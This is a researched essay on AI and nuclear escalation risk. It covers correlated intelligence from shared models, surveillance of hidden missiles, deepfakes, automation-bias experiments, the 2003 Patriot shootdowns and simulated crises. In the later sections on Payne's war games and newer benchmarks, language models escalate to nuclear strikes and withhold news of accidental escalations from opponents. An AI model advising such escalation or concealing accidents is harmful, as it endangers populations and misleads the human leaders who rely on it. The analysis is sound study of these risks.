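Historians of Able Archer have had to deal with accounts that look independent but repeat the same evidence. Miles found that four of the main sources for the idea that the exercise nearly led to war were essentially versions of Gordievsky's recollections, and that many later writers relied on those sources. Books that repeat his story add little to the evidence unless they have other sources.

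Intelligence reports can mislead a leader in the same way. Suppose that the leader puts the chance of an attack at 1 in 1,000, and that two agencies then report preparations for one. Each report makes an attack 20 times likelier, in the sense that such a report is 20 times as likely to appear if an attack is coming as if it isn't. These figures are invented. Bayes' rule, which the previous section used for alarms, is simpler here if the chance is expressed as odds:

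new odds = old odds × 20

The odds start at 1 to 999. The first report raises them to 20 to 999, a chance of about 2 per cent. If the second report is independent, meaning that an error in one does not make an error in the other more likely, it multiplies the odds by 20 again. They become 400 to 999, a chance of about 29 per cent.

But if both agencies based their reports on the same model output, the second report adds no new evidence, and the chance of an attack is still about 2 per cent.

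| Number of reports | Chance of attack if all are independent | Chance of attack if all rest on one model output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 2% | About 2% |
| 2 | About 29% | About 2% |
| 3 | About 89% | About 2% |

A leader who mistook three copies of one finding for three separate findings would go from thinking an attack very unlikely to thinking it almost certain. In real cases, the findings would often be partly independent. If the agencies used the same model on different photographs, the second report might double the odds instead of multiplying them by 20, putting the chance of an attack at about 4 per cent.

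A shared model can also miss a real threat. If several agencies use the same model and it cannot recognise a new type of launcher, they may all report that nothing is happening, and their agreement would be falsely reassuring.

Consulting more agencies helps only if they use different evidence or methods. To judge this, a leader's staff would need to know which model and raw data each report relied on. Shanahan recommends that US leaders require explicit disclosure of any generative AI used in assessments that support nuclear options. He wants officials to study in advance how generative AI influences these assessments, because there may be no time to ask in a crisis. The disclosure rule would have to apply to intelligence agencies as well.

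### Conventional attacks on nuclear systems

AI outside the nuclear system could cause escalation through false confidence, and it might also lead a military to attack or threaten its opponent's nuclear forces, even if that military wanted only a conventional war.

In a war with a nuclear-armed state, some radar stations on a target list might also provide warning of nuclear attack, and some mobile launchers might carry either conventional or nuclear missiles. Software that ranked radars by their threat to aircraft could put an early-warning radar near the top unless someone had recorded that it also warned of nuclear attack. If the radar were then struck, the victim might think the attacker was trying to blind it before a nuclear strike. This would be inadvertent escalation, as in the earlier example of the shared satellite.

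A person could catch the mistake, but the pace of an AI-assisted campaign would make that harder. One team checking 1,000 targets in a day, one after another, would have less than a minute and a half for each. Several teams can work at once, and planners can check many targets before a war begins, but they would have less opportunity to check targets that the software found during the fighting.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* also raises the possibility of "artificial escalation", in which each side's AI reacts to moves that the other side's AI recommended. If one system advised moving launchers to safety, the other might identify the movement as preparation for an attack and recommend a response. Commanders might hesitate to slow the exchange if they believed their opponent was already acting at machine speed.

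### Finding hidden missiles and submarines

Many second-strike weapons survive by being hard to find, which is why Russia and China put some missiles on mobile launchers instead of in fixed silos. AI could make them easier to find by searching more images and sensor readings than human analysts could examine. Shanahan thinks widespread, continuous AI monitoring of these forces would be especially destabilising. Such monitoring could create the same "use it or lose it" pressure that King feared from hacking.

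The Soviet Union had a similar worry about its submarines without AI. According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, only about 15 to 18 per cent of Soviet missile submarines were normally on patrol or travelling to their patrol areas, and the Soviet Union had learned from a spy ring how successfully the United States was tracking its submarines. Soviet bombers were also vulnerable because they were not ready to take off quickly. The board believed the Soviet Union compensated by keeping its land-based missiles at high readiness, with about 95 per cent able to launch within several minutes. Fear for its submarines may therefore have made the Soviet Union rely more on weapons that its leaders could feel pressure to launch on warning of an attack.

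It would still be very difficult to find an entire force. Suppose that a state has 50 mobile launchers and that its enemy has a 90 per cent chance of locating each one at a given moment. If the chances are independent, the probability of locating all 50 is:

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005, or about 0.5 per cent

If an attacker had a 90 per cent chance of locating each of 50 launchers, five would remain hidden on average, and a few surviving missiles could do terrible damage. Raising the chance for each launcher to 99 per cent would raise the probability of locating all 50 to about 61 per cent. A small improvement in tracking can therefore make a great difference once tracking is very good. The attacker would also have to destroy the launchers before they moved, and camouflage that hid one launcher from the model might hide several.

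Britain normally has one submarine on patrol, so numbers give it much less protection. An enemy with a 10 per cent chance of locating that submarine would have the same chance of locating Britain's whole force at sea. It is still uncertain whether an enemy could track submarines this reliably. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a 2026 discussion with two former US arms control officials, lists AI that could make the oceans "transparent" among future capabilities.

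A state might react to the threat of better surveillance before its enemy had developed it. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that both "actual and imagined" advances in surveillance could make a state fear for its mobile launchers. The state could respond by building more weapons. In a crisis, it might move its launchers, send more submarines to sea or give local commanders more authority. These steps could protect its ability to retaliate, but an opponent might interpret them as preparations for a first strike.

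Surveillance satellites and equipment for hunting submarines also serve conventional forces. A ban on AI in NC3 would allow a state to use AI in them without limit, even to find another country's nuclear weapons.

### Fabricated evidence

The third way outside AI could cause escalation is through false evidence. Shanahan suggests that an adversary could use deepfakes, which are convincing audio, pictures or video made with AI, to invent statements by political or military leaders during a crisis. A language model could also write disinformation for particular audiences, including false messages that appear to come from inside a country's armed forces.

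*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* goes further and warns that a convincing fake of an intended nuclear action might push leaders who had no time to check it towards a nuclear response. That seems unlikely if the fake is the only evidence. A video of a president ordering an attack would not make missiles appear on infrared satellites or radar, and leaders could call the other government. Neither Shanahan nor *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* describes a real case in which a deepfake changed a state's nuclear alert level.

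A fake could do more harm earlier in a crisis, when leaders are deciding whether to mobilise or how to interpret an opponent's exercise. A video of a general discussing a surprise attack might make a later sensor fault look like the attack he described. It could also create public pressure on a leader to respond. If several news organisations and intelligence sources repeated the video, their reports might look independent even though they all relied on the same fake, making the danger appear greater still.

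A government that knows fakes exist might also disbelieve a genuine recording of a rival president denying any plan to attack. Direct lines between governments, with ways to confirm who is speaking, would help leaders tell genuine messages from fakes. Software that detects fakes might also help, but it would be one more AI system whose mistakes could mislead a leader.

### How better intelligence could calm a crisis

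AI could also help leaders discover that an apparent threat is harmless. In the invented example of the missile base, AI might compare the photograph with years of earlier images and find that the launchers leave on the same date every year for training. A radar satellite could image the base through the cloud and show that half the supposed launchers were fuel trucks. If the leader learned this before raising the alert, AI would have prevented a dangerous mistake.

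Chris McGuire, a former State Department nuclear specialist, makes a similar case for AI inside the nuclear system. He told ChinaTalk that the slogan "no AI in NC3" was "profoundly wrong", because AI would greatly improve early warning and detection. He wanted to bar AI only from the decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan also lists possible benefits, including better awareness of events and tools for checking that states comply with arms control agreements.

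The experience of 1983 and 1984 gives this argument some support. In June 1984 the director of the CIA sent President Ronald Reagan a memo describing many signs that Soviet fears might be genuine. Reagan called the events "really scary", according to Jones and colleagues. He had already written in his diary a week after Able Archer that the United States should assure the Soviet Union it did not intend to attack.

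It is less clear that the intelligence changed Reagan's policy. Robert McFarlane, his former national security adviser, remembered discussing Gordievsky's reports with him but doubted they had much effect. He said Reagan had long planned to build up American strength in his first term and return to diplomacy in his second.

More accurate intelligence can also reassure one side while alarming the other. A government whose satellites show all of its opponent's launchers in their shelters has good reason to think no attack is imminent. The opponent may be less comfortable if it knows that the same satellites could guide an attack on those launchers. Shanahan thinks the risks of AI probably outweigh its benefits where it greatly speeds up nuclear decisions or reduces human involvement in a launch. He does not make that judgement about all military intelligence, and he expects AI to be useful,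 with little risk, in areas such as weapon safety and security.

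## Whether a person relying on machine advice is in control

Governments usually respond to fears about AI in nuclear systems by promising that a person will make the decision. But that person may simply approve whatever the machine recommends, which would not break a pledge such as Britain's. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) therefore calls for agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into working safeguards.

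### What control requires

A person controls a decision if their own judgement could change the outcome when the machine is wrong. For that, they need time to think and evidence besides the machine's output, such as a raw sensor reading or a call to another command post. They also need to know roughly how the machine goes wrong, so they can tell when to doubt it. And they must be free to refuse its advice, which depends on their formal authority and on what their training and superiors have taught them to do. Too little of one can make the others useless. For example, an officer who has an hour to decide but can see only the machine's output has little way to check it.

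Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, doubts that officials could understand current AI well enough. Under pressure, they may be unable to check why a model recommends a particular response. If the software also works faster than people can follow, operators may become mere observers. She adds that people can skew a decision by trusting AI too much or too little, even when the AI has not failed.

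People who trust a machine too much accept its output without enough checking, which is called automation bias. They may follow bad advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the machine raised no alert (an error of omission). People can also trust a machine too little and prefer their own judgement even though the machine is more reliable, which is called algorithm aversion.

### Experiments on following machine advice

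Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia, China and the UK. Each person practised telling their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. In each of ten test rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds an adviser then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and the person could keep or change their answer. The adviser was either an AI or a human analyst, and either thoroughly tested or still in testing.

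People who knew least about AI changed their answer after about 20 per cent of its suggestions. The figure was 25 per cent for those with a little more knowledge and experience, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know a little about a subject tend to overrate their understanding of it. People were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch after AI advice in harder rounds. Telling them that the AI was well tested raised the likelihood by less than two points.

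These effects are modest, and they measure all switching, including from a wrong answer to a right one. In practice, people got an average of only 2.65 aircraft right out of five, barely better than guessing, so it may be quite reasonable for them to take advice.

Officers should be better at such tasks. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

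| Measure | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Same, in rounds with wrong advice only, adjusted for differences between the groups | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The last row is doubtful evidence of the widespread algorithm aversion that Kahn and colleagues see in it. They say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, which gave 516 rounds for cadets. But 236 cadets each played five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions used an AI, so there were only about 524 easier rounds with AI advice in total (236 × 5 × 4/9). The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the cadet and the AI already agreed, where keeping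 the first answer did not mean rejecting the AI's advice.

The result for wrong advice is more secure. Cadets were better at the task, so they probably began with more right answers that bad advice could spoil, yet they still gave in to it less often than the public did. The reason is less clear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training helps, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Measured knowledge of AI did not explain the difference, and the public took part in 2022, three years before the cadets.

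Cadets also switched almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser, human or AI, as for one still in testing (8.5 against 4.6 per cent), while the young members of the public hardly distinguished between the two. In the experiment the well-tested adviser was no more likely to be right, although favouring it seems sensible. An official who relied on a warning model's test record could likewise be misled if the tests had not covered the kind of crisis under way.

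Neither experiment included senior officers or political leaders, and neither measured errors of omission. Both made people commit to an answer before they saw the advice. A warning officer may see the computer's classification first and have no opinion of their own to defend, so the experiments may well underestimate how much people would rely on AI at work.

### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews destroyed two allied aircraft with Patriot, a highly automated system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. Patriot can run in a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator approves, or an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it.

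On the night of 22 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to Kuwait when a Patriot crew's radar misidentified it as a radar-homing missile coming straight at them. The crew sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. They got no answer and fired, killing the pilot and navigator.

The RAF inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found many contributory causes. Patriot's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad for Iraq because they covered models from all over the world, and the Tornado's descent happened to fit them. The aircraft's identification equipment had a fault that its crew did not know about, and the Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a second kind of query. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States,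 so the operators had little information about other aircraft nearby.

The operators had about a minute to decide. The army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little practice at recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. They did have the final say, and US Central Command concluded that they had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

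Commanders then tried to give people more control. They left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before it fired. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, explains how this failed on 2 April. Radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at the battalion's command post ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them and not realising that the order would release a weapon. Because the system was in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. There was no missile to hit, and the interceptor struck a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

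Accounts differ on who was at fault. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a news report on the military investigation, says two batteries had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers violated launch procedures. An army board recommended a reprimand for the officer for not stopping the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since both crews had done what the army trained them to do. The board itself criticised that training for teaching "rote drills" at the expense of critical thinking.

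The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, thought Patriot's largely automatic procedure was better suited to heavy missile attacks than to the war in Iraq. Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles in a month when coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile. With so many friendly aircraft in view, even very rare mistakes were likely to kill someone. The board wanted operators to have more control. But it judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, because none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

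The automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier US system built to shoot down missiles at the start of a nuclear war. Hawley thinks that near-complete automation was reasonable for Safeguard, but that the army copied it into Patriot without considering how much more cluttered and ambiguous Patriot's surroundings would be. A rule had required "positive human control" of such systems for about 20 years, but in his experience officials thought "a warm body" at the console was enough to meet it. He concluded that an automated system run by a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

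People assessing a nuclear warning have some advantages that the Patriot crews lacked. In November 1979, duty officers could check their screens against the sensors. A president would have advisers and a few minutes to decide, instead of one minute. But those advisers might all rely on the same computer assessment, and a president who hears only a summary has less independent information than the duty officers do.

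### Whether AI leaves less time

Daryl Kimball, the director of the Arms Control Association, an American campaign group, argues that AI could speed up nuclear operations so much that people can no longer properly oversee the decisions or the plans behind them. His speech *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the head of US Strategic Command as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission of analysing vast amounts of data. Kimball gives no evidence that these tools have shortened any nuclear decision.

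Faster analysis does not make an enemy missile arrive sooner. For a leader who wants to launch before impact, the time for deliberation is:

flight time − time to detect and assess the attack − time to send and carry out the order

A shorter assessment leaves the leader more time, but the leader may not use the extra time. Suppose a satellite detects a launch at minute 0, radar can confirm it at minute 12, and the president must give any order to launch by minute 18. AI cuts the president's briefing from ten minutes to five.

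| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| President hears of the warning | Minute 10 | Minute 5 |
| Radar confirms or contradicts it | Minute 12 | Minute 12 |
| Last moment to order a launch | Minute 18 | Minute 18 |
| Time available | 8 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Decision, if the president takes 6 minutes | Minute 16 | Minute 11 |

AI gives the president five more minutes to decide, but a president who still takes only six minutes will decide without the radar's evidence, because no software can make the radar detect a missile that has not yet come into its view. A rule that nobody may order a launch until both kinds of sensor have detected an attack would prevent this, and would allow the president to use the extra time to question the warning.

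A leader is more likely to spend saved minutes on deliberation if the deadline is fixed and the country's weapons can survive an attack. The leader is more likely to use them to act sooner if moving first brings an advantage, such as hitting mobile launchers before they disperse. A leader may also act sooner out of fear that a rival can now decide faster, even though missile flight times have not changed.

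In conventional war, militaries have mostly used the time machines save to act sooner. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that in the war with Iran, the Maven software got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, which helped the United States strike thousands of targets. In earlier use by an American army corps, 20 people with Maven matched a 2003 targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 support staff, but this left fewer people to notice a mistake. The Patriot crews were also trained to act quickly, although waiting would probably have saved the Tornado.

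The claim that AI shortens decision time is therefore mainly a prediction about what people will do with faster analysis. These cases make it plausible, but a commander choosing conventional targets loses little by acting quickly, while a president considering nuclear war has strong reason to check for mistakes first.

### Leaders without machine advice

People make terrible mistakes without machines, and sometimes by ignoring them. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own mistaken judgement instead. More human control would not have saved the airliner. The KGB officers who reported signs of an attack they did not believe in were also acting without AI.

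The fair comparison for people who rely on AI is with real officials, not with an ideal leader who weighs everything calmly. Even a fallible adviser might improve on real officials. But an accurate adviser can make people careless. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

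Suppose, using invented figures, that one AI assessment in 100 is wrong and officers catch half the errors. Five errors in every 1,000 assessments then get through. Suppose a better model is wrong only once in 1,000 assessments, but officers trust it so much that they catch just one error in ten. Fewer than one error in every 1,000 assessments then gets through, so in this example the better model is still much safer, even though officers check it less carefully.

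The better model's accuracy in peacetime is reassuring only if it lasts in a crisis, because the officers learned to trust the model in ordinary conditions. If an unfamiliar crisis makes it as unreliable as the old one, and the officers still catch only one error in ten, nine errors in 1,000 will get through, nearly twice as many as before.

### Reducing over-reliance

Telling people to stay alert is not enough. Patriot operators spent long periods in which nothing happened, and a general described the problem to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks it is unrealistic to expect someone who only monitors a machine to stay vigilant. People who seldom do the work themselves are also slower to notice a fault and to take over.

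Hawley recommends that crews build trust gradually by learning where the system is and is not reliable, and that they practise on difficult cases instead of routine drills. After 2003 the army added incidents like the two shootdowns to its training and taught operators to question Patriot's classifications. Yet in 2017 Hawley reported that crews still made similar mistakes in tests when events departed from the script. He blamed short training and the army's habit of moving people to new jobs before they became proficient. A president or prime minister would have even less practice, and might have to judge an AI warning of nuclear attack for the first time during a real crisis.

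Research that Kahn and colleagues cite suggests that the most effective software designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations from the AI that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. An explanation also comes from the same system that may have made a mistake, so it cannot replace a separate source of information.

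Saltini likewise thinks AI is most useful in narrow tasks with human oversight and a back-up system. In nuclear warning, this could mean showing officers the raw sensor data alongside the AI's assessment, or asking for their own view before they see the assessment. Participants in the two experiments also gave their own view first, but neither experiment tested whether this order reduces over-reliance.

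Tighter human control can also make a defence too slow to work. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because there is often no time to ask permission before a ballistic missile lands. He still favours high automation against a mass missile attack, which could overwhelm human operators. That reasoning applies to missile defence because an interceptor is useless once the missile has landed, whereas a state with a secure second-strike force can wait before retaliating with nuclear weapons.

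## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

The harm a person does by trusting a machine depends on the machine's advice. Several researchers have studied the advice of language models by having them play national leaders in invented crises, or by asking them what a real country should do. The study that drew the most press attention was *AI Arms and Influence* by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, which appeared in February 2026. Payne (2026) had three models lead rival nuclear powers against one another. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* noted that the paper had not been peer reviewed.

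### How Payne's games worked

The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two invented states, Alpha and Beta, loosely resembled the Cold War superpowers. Alpha had better technology and 1,944 nuclear warheads, while Beta had 347 warheads but a much larger army. The games used seven crisis scenarios, including a race for rare minerals and a plot to overthrow the government.

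In every turn, each model went through three steps without seeing what the other was choosing:

1. **Reflection:** it assessed the situation and how far to believe the opponent.
2. **Forecast:** it predicted the opponent's next action and said how confident it was.
3. **Decision:** it announced an intended action and then chose a real one, which could be different.

The models chose from a ladder of 30 options. Eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one was a return to the starting positions. Another 11 covered diplomatic, economic and conventional military pressure. The top ten were nuclear, from announcing that nuclear weapons were "under consideration" to attacking the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each option a value, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for strategic nuclear war, but the models received only the descriptions.

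After each turn, the side that had chosen the higher option gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the two choices was wider. A side won outright if it led by five points. Otherwise, the side with more territory won when time ran out. Nine games had no deadline except a general limit of 40 turns, and the other 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns written into the scenario.

Payne also included accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear option, even a threat, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the program would replace it with an option up to three rungs higher. Only the side that had the accident knew that the escalation was unintended.

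### What the 95 per cent refers to

Press accounts disagreed about the main result. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* began by reporting that the models launched nuclear strikes in 95 per cent of scenarios, but two paragraphs later said that 95 per cent of games involved nuclear signalling. King's College London's press release, *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, referred to threats. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* reported that at least one weapon went off in 20 of the 21 games.

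The paper reports that both sides made nuclear signals in 95 per cent of games and, later, that 95 per cent of games "saw tactical nuclear use". The second claim is less certain than the first, because Payne counted every game in which an action had a value of 450 or more. A tactical strike has a value of 450, but two of the options above it, at 850 and 950, are threats to destroy cities. A model could choose either without having used a nuclear weapon, and Payne says that on three occasions states made such threats before anyone had used one. The count also appears to include actions that the accident rule had moved up the escalation ladder.

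At least one side reached the level of a tactical strike or higher in 20 of the 21 games. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, in which neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. Most of the other 20 games probably included an actual strike, but the paper does not give the number of games in which a model deliberately used a nuclear weapon.

A figure for whole games also makes nuclear use look more frequent than it was. An average game had about 16 turns and so about 31 separate choices. If each choice had an independent 10 per cent chance of reaching the tactical level, the chance of reaching it at least once in a game would be:

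1 − 0.9³¹ ≈ 0.96, or 96 per cent

The real choices were not independent, but 10 per cent is a reasonable figure. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, points out that even the most aggressive model chose options at this level no more than 11 per cent of the time.

### Results by model

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
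|---|---|---|---|
| Games won against other models | 8 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Won without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Won with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Reached tactical nuclear use or higher | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Reached a threat against cities or higher | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| Reached strategic nuclear war | 0% | 14% | 7% |

Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but most of its more aggressive moves went further than it had announced. It often threatened cities but never attacked them. Gemini was the least predictable, and its actions matched its announcements only half the time.

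Strategic nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a scenario about an expected enemy first strike. GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident. It had chosen a final warning in one case and several tactical strikes in the other, and the program raised both to an attack on cities. Payne reports this clearly but writes elsewhere that GPT-5.2 "proved willing" to go that far. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* reasonably objects to that wording, and to a rule under which accidents could only escalate the conflict.

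There were 46 accidents in 18 of the games. No model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although the prompts suggested considering it. A leader in a real crisis would have good reason to say so at once over a direct line, but keeping quiet might have been an advantage in the game, so this is weak evidence of what a model would advise after a real accident.

### Deadlines and the absence of concessions

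GPT-5.2 changed most when it faced a deadline. In games without a deadline, the median of its highest actions was 175, the value for moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. With a deadline, the median rose to 900, between the values for the two threats against cities. In one game, it was behind on the last turn and launched a nuclear strike. Its stated reason was that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat".

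Payne argues that OpenAI trained the model on human ratings that favoured restraint, which raised its threshold for escalation but did not make it absolute. He acknowledges that nobody outside the company can prove this, and that his games cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario. In the first-strike scenario, both players were told that success required "decisive nuclear action". The regime-survival instructions included the phrase "all options must be considered". The instructions for scenarios without deadlines included warnings against looking weak, but no recommendation to use nuclear weapons. Payne mentions earlier rounds in which GPT-5.2 held back without an enforced deadline, even when told that its survival depended on striking first. Those rounds would suggest that the deadline itself affected the model, but he describes no such game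 among the 21.

Another experiment also suggests that deadlines matter. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), every observed game with a known end led to conflict, as game theory predicts. Nobody can punish an attack on the last turn, so neither side gains by holding back. If both sides expect an attack then, they have less reason to hold back on the turn before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier turn. GPT-5.2 may therefore have been responding sensibly to the rules. A real government seldom faces a date after which its actions have no consequences, though a leader might feel that way if missiles seemed to be on their way.

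The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none of them chose any of the eight concessions in any game. The mildest action they took was returning to the starting positions, which they chose 45 times, or about 7 per cent of the time.

The scoring explains much of this. The side that escalated more gained territory, and the rules gave no reward for peace. They also favoured using nuclear weapons. A threat to destroy cities counted as a much lower rung until somebody had used a nuclear weapon. An attack on cities ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose it in the same turn, so a side that attacked alone could win. In reality, the victim's surviving missiles could still destroy the attacker. The scoring may not be the whole explanation, though, because no model ever made even the smallest concession, a symbolic gesture worth five points less than returning to the starting positions.

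### Earlier experiments and human players

An earlier study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), tested five models that are now old, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. They ran the foreign and military policy of invented nations, while another model described the consequences. The five players could negotiate, trade, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), which summarises the results, all five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and most of the models took violent or nuclear actions, but only rarely. The study is an early sign that models could escalate unpredictably, but its rates are weak evidence of how current models would behave.

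Neither Payne nor Rivera and colleagues had people play the same game as the models, so their results cannot show that models are more warlike than human leaders. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with people in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, with two moves and 21 possible actions. According to skyresearch's critical blog post, *Did Kenneth Payne's nuclear AI study fuel a credibility crisis for Anthropic?*, the human players were 214 national security experts.

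The models and the experts agreed on about half of the actions. On the others they differed systematically, but the differences depended on the model and on whether the researchers asked it directly for a team's decision or first had it write out a discussion among the players. The simulated discussions contained little real exchange, and the models could not reproduce the effect of a player's background or preferences. Payne cites the study as showing that models were "significantly more aggressive" than people, which is a stronger claim than the study's own summary, where the emphasis is on how much the results varied. The game also had no nuclear options, so it can't show whether people or models would be quicker to use nuclear weapons.

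### Tests of newer models

Nobody appears to have independently repeated Payne's tournament, but researchers have since asked more recent models different questions. The largest of these tests is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from CSIS and the company Scale AI. The researchers asked eight American and Chinese models to recommend actions in 151 situations written by international relations experts, with real countries in the leading role. In the 76 situations that were crises, the options were no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, and a threat or use of nuclear force.

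Each of the eight models recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers about these crises, but recommended a nuclear threat in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model. One of them, GPT-5.2, had reached the level of a tactical strike in every deadline game Payne ran. A single recommendation is not directly comparable with a game of many turns, but the difference suggests that Payne's rules and scenarios strongly influenced his results.

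The models' advice also varied by country. On average, they recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of this difference may be reasonable, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. When the researchers added sentences to the prompts saying that the state's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible, the rate rose significantly for only three models, by at most about eight percentage points.

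Jensen and colleagues put every question to every model five times, with the options in random order. All five answers agreed in only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. In 24 per cent, the same model's answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. The researchers used a setting that allows some randomness, which accounts for part of this variation, but an official using a model might well have a similar setting.

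Such inconsistency could mislead a government. Suppose that a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five. If five officers each ask it the same question, the chance that at least one of them receives that recommendation is:

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67, or 67 per cent

An officer who already favoured a threat could then show colleagues the one answer that supported it.

The language a model works in can also change how often it launches a nuclear strike. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, compared launch rates in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese from desperate, balanced and dominant positions. The table gives the percentage of runs in which three Claude models launched, with 30 runs for each combination.

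| Model | Desperate position: English / Japanese | Balanced position: English / Japanese | Dominant position: English / Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90 / 43 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97 / 90 | 93 / 17 | 40 / 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 / 0 | 33 / 0 | 7 / 0 |

These launch rates are far higher than the rates of nuclear use Jensen and colleagues found, and they differ greatly between models from the same company. Opus, when working in English, launched only in a desperate position, while Sonnet usually launched in a balanced one too. Working in Japanese did not make every model more cautious; it had no such effect on Google's Gemini Flash 3.

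Models can also sound much more cautious when analysing a crisis than when leading a country through one. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026), several models assessed the war with Iran as it unfolded. They tended to rate a nuclear detonation as highly unlikely and indirect nuclear threats as more plausible. They were forecasting what others would do, and Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the result does not show that the same models would recommend restraint to a nuclear-armed state.

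### What the results mean for advice and for launch

Critics can fairly say that Payne's crises were invented and his rules rewarded aggression. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2026) argues that his study offers little insight into a nuclear conflict controlled by people. Payne calls the scenarios "deliberately artificial" and says no one proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. He told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that nobody was giving a chatbot "the keys to missile silos", but models were already advising human strategists.

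The models also had nothing at stake, and Payne suggests that human restraint may depend partly on fear, which a model does not feel. This makes the games less like a human leader's decision but no less like machine advice, because a model advising a president in a real war would have nothing at stake either. A more serious difference is that a model advising real leaders would have intelligence reports, instructions from its users and people questioning its answers. Jensen and colleagues therefore want researchers to test complete systems and to study whether a model's tendencies change what people decide.

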